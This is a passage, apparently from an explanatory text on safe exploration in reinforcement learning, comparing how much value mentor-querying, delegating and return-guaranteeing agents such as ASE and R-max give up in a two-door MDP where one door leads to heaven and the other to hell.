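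At the door, the agent first asks the mentor, because it has never been in a situation like s0. A well-informed mentor stays in the bad MDP and opens the door in the good one, and the agent does the same. Later it may act in s0 without asking, but it asks again before doing anything the mentor has not done there or nearby, so it never opens the door on its own initiative.

The agent loses this protection if similar situations have different dangers. Suppose two adjacent doors lead to heaven and hell. If the mentor has opened the good one, the agent may regard the other as familiar and open it without asking. Plaut and colleagues reply that a good description of the situations would place these doors far apart. In their example, if the risk of cancer rises abruptly when a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm, a spot of 3.1 mm is not similar to one of 3 mm. The agent does not need to know the description,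 but it must be able to measure distances in it perfectly. They compare this ability to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and building one is a major open problem.

### The price of caution

The table shows how much value each agent loses in the two door MDPs, measured from the first step with γ = 0.99. The advisor opens a good door one time in ten, and the agent delegates at every step until it has an answer.

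| Agent | Loss if the door is bad | Loss if the door is good |
|---|---|---|
| R-max, which opens the door at once | 50 | 0 |
| The same with one try per action and one rescue | 1.5 | 0 |
| ASE | 0 | 49 |
| Delegation to an advisor | 0 | 4.3 |
| Questions to a mentor who knows where the door leads | 0 | 0 |
| Questions to a mentor who never opens doors he doesn't know | 0 | 49 |

The two losses of 49 do not count under ASE's theorem or the mentor theorem, because ASE is compared only with policies that can return, and the other agent only with its mentor, who also left the door shut. Either agent can lose half of what it could have had and still meet its guarantee.

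Leaving the door shut is sensible if it protects something valuable, as in the earlier case where staying earns 0.97 per step. If staying earns only 0.01 per step, it is worth 1 in total, but ASE still doesn't open the door because it requires a way back. It gives up 98 in the good MDP to avoid losing 1 in the bad one. An agent that weighed the two outcomes would open the door even if it thought the chance of heaven was only 2 per cent.
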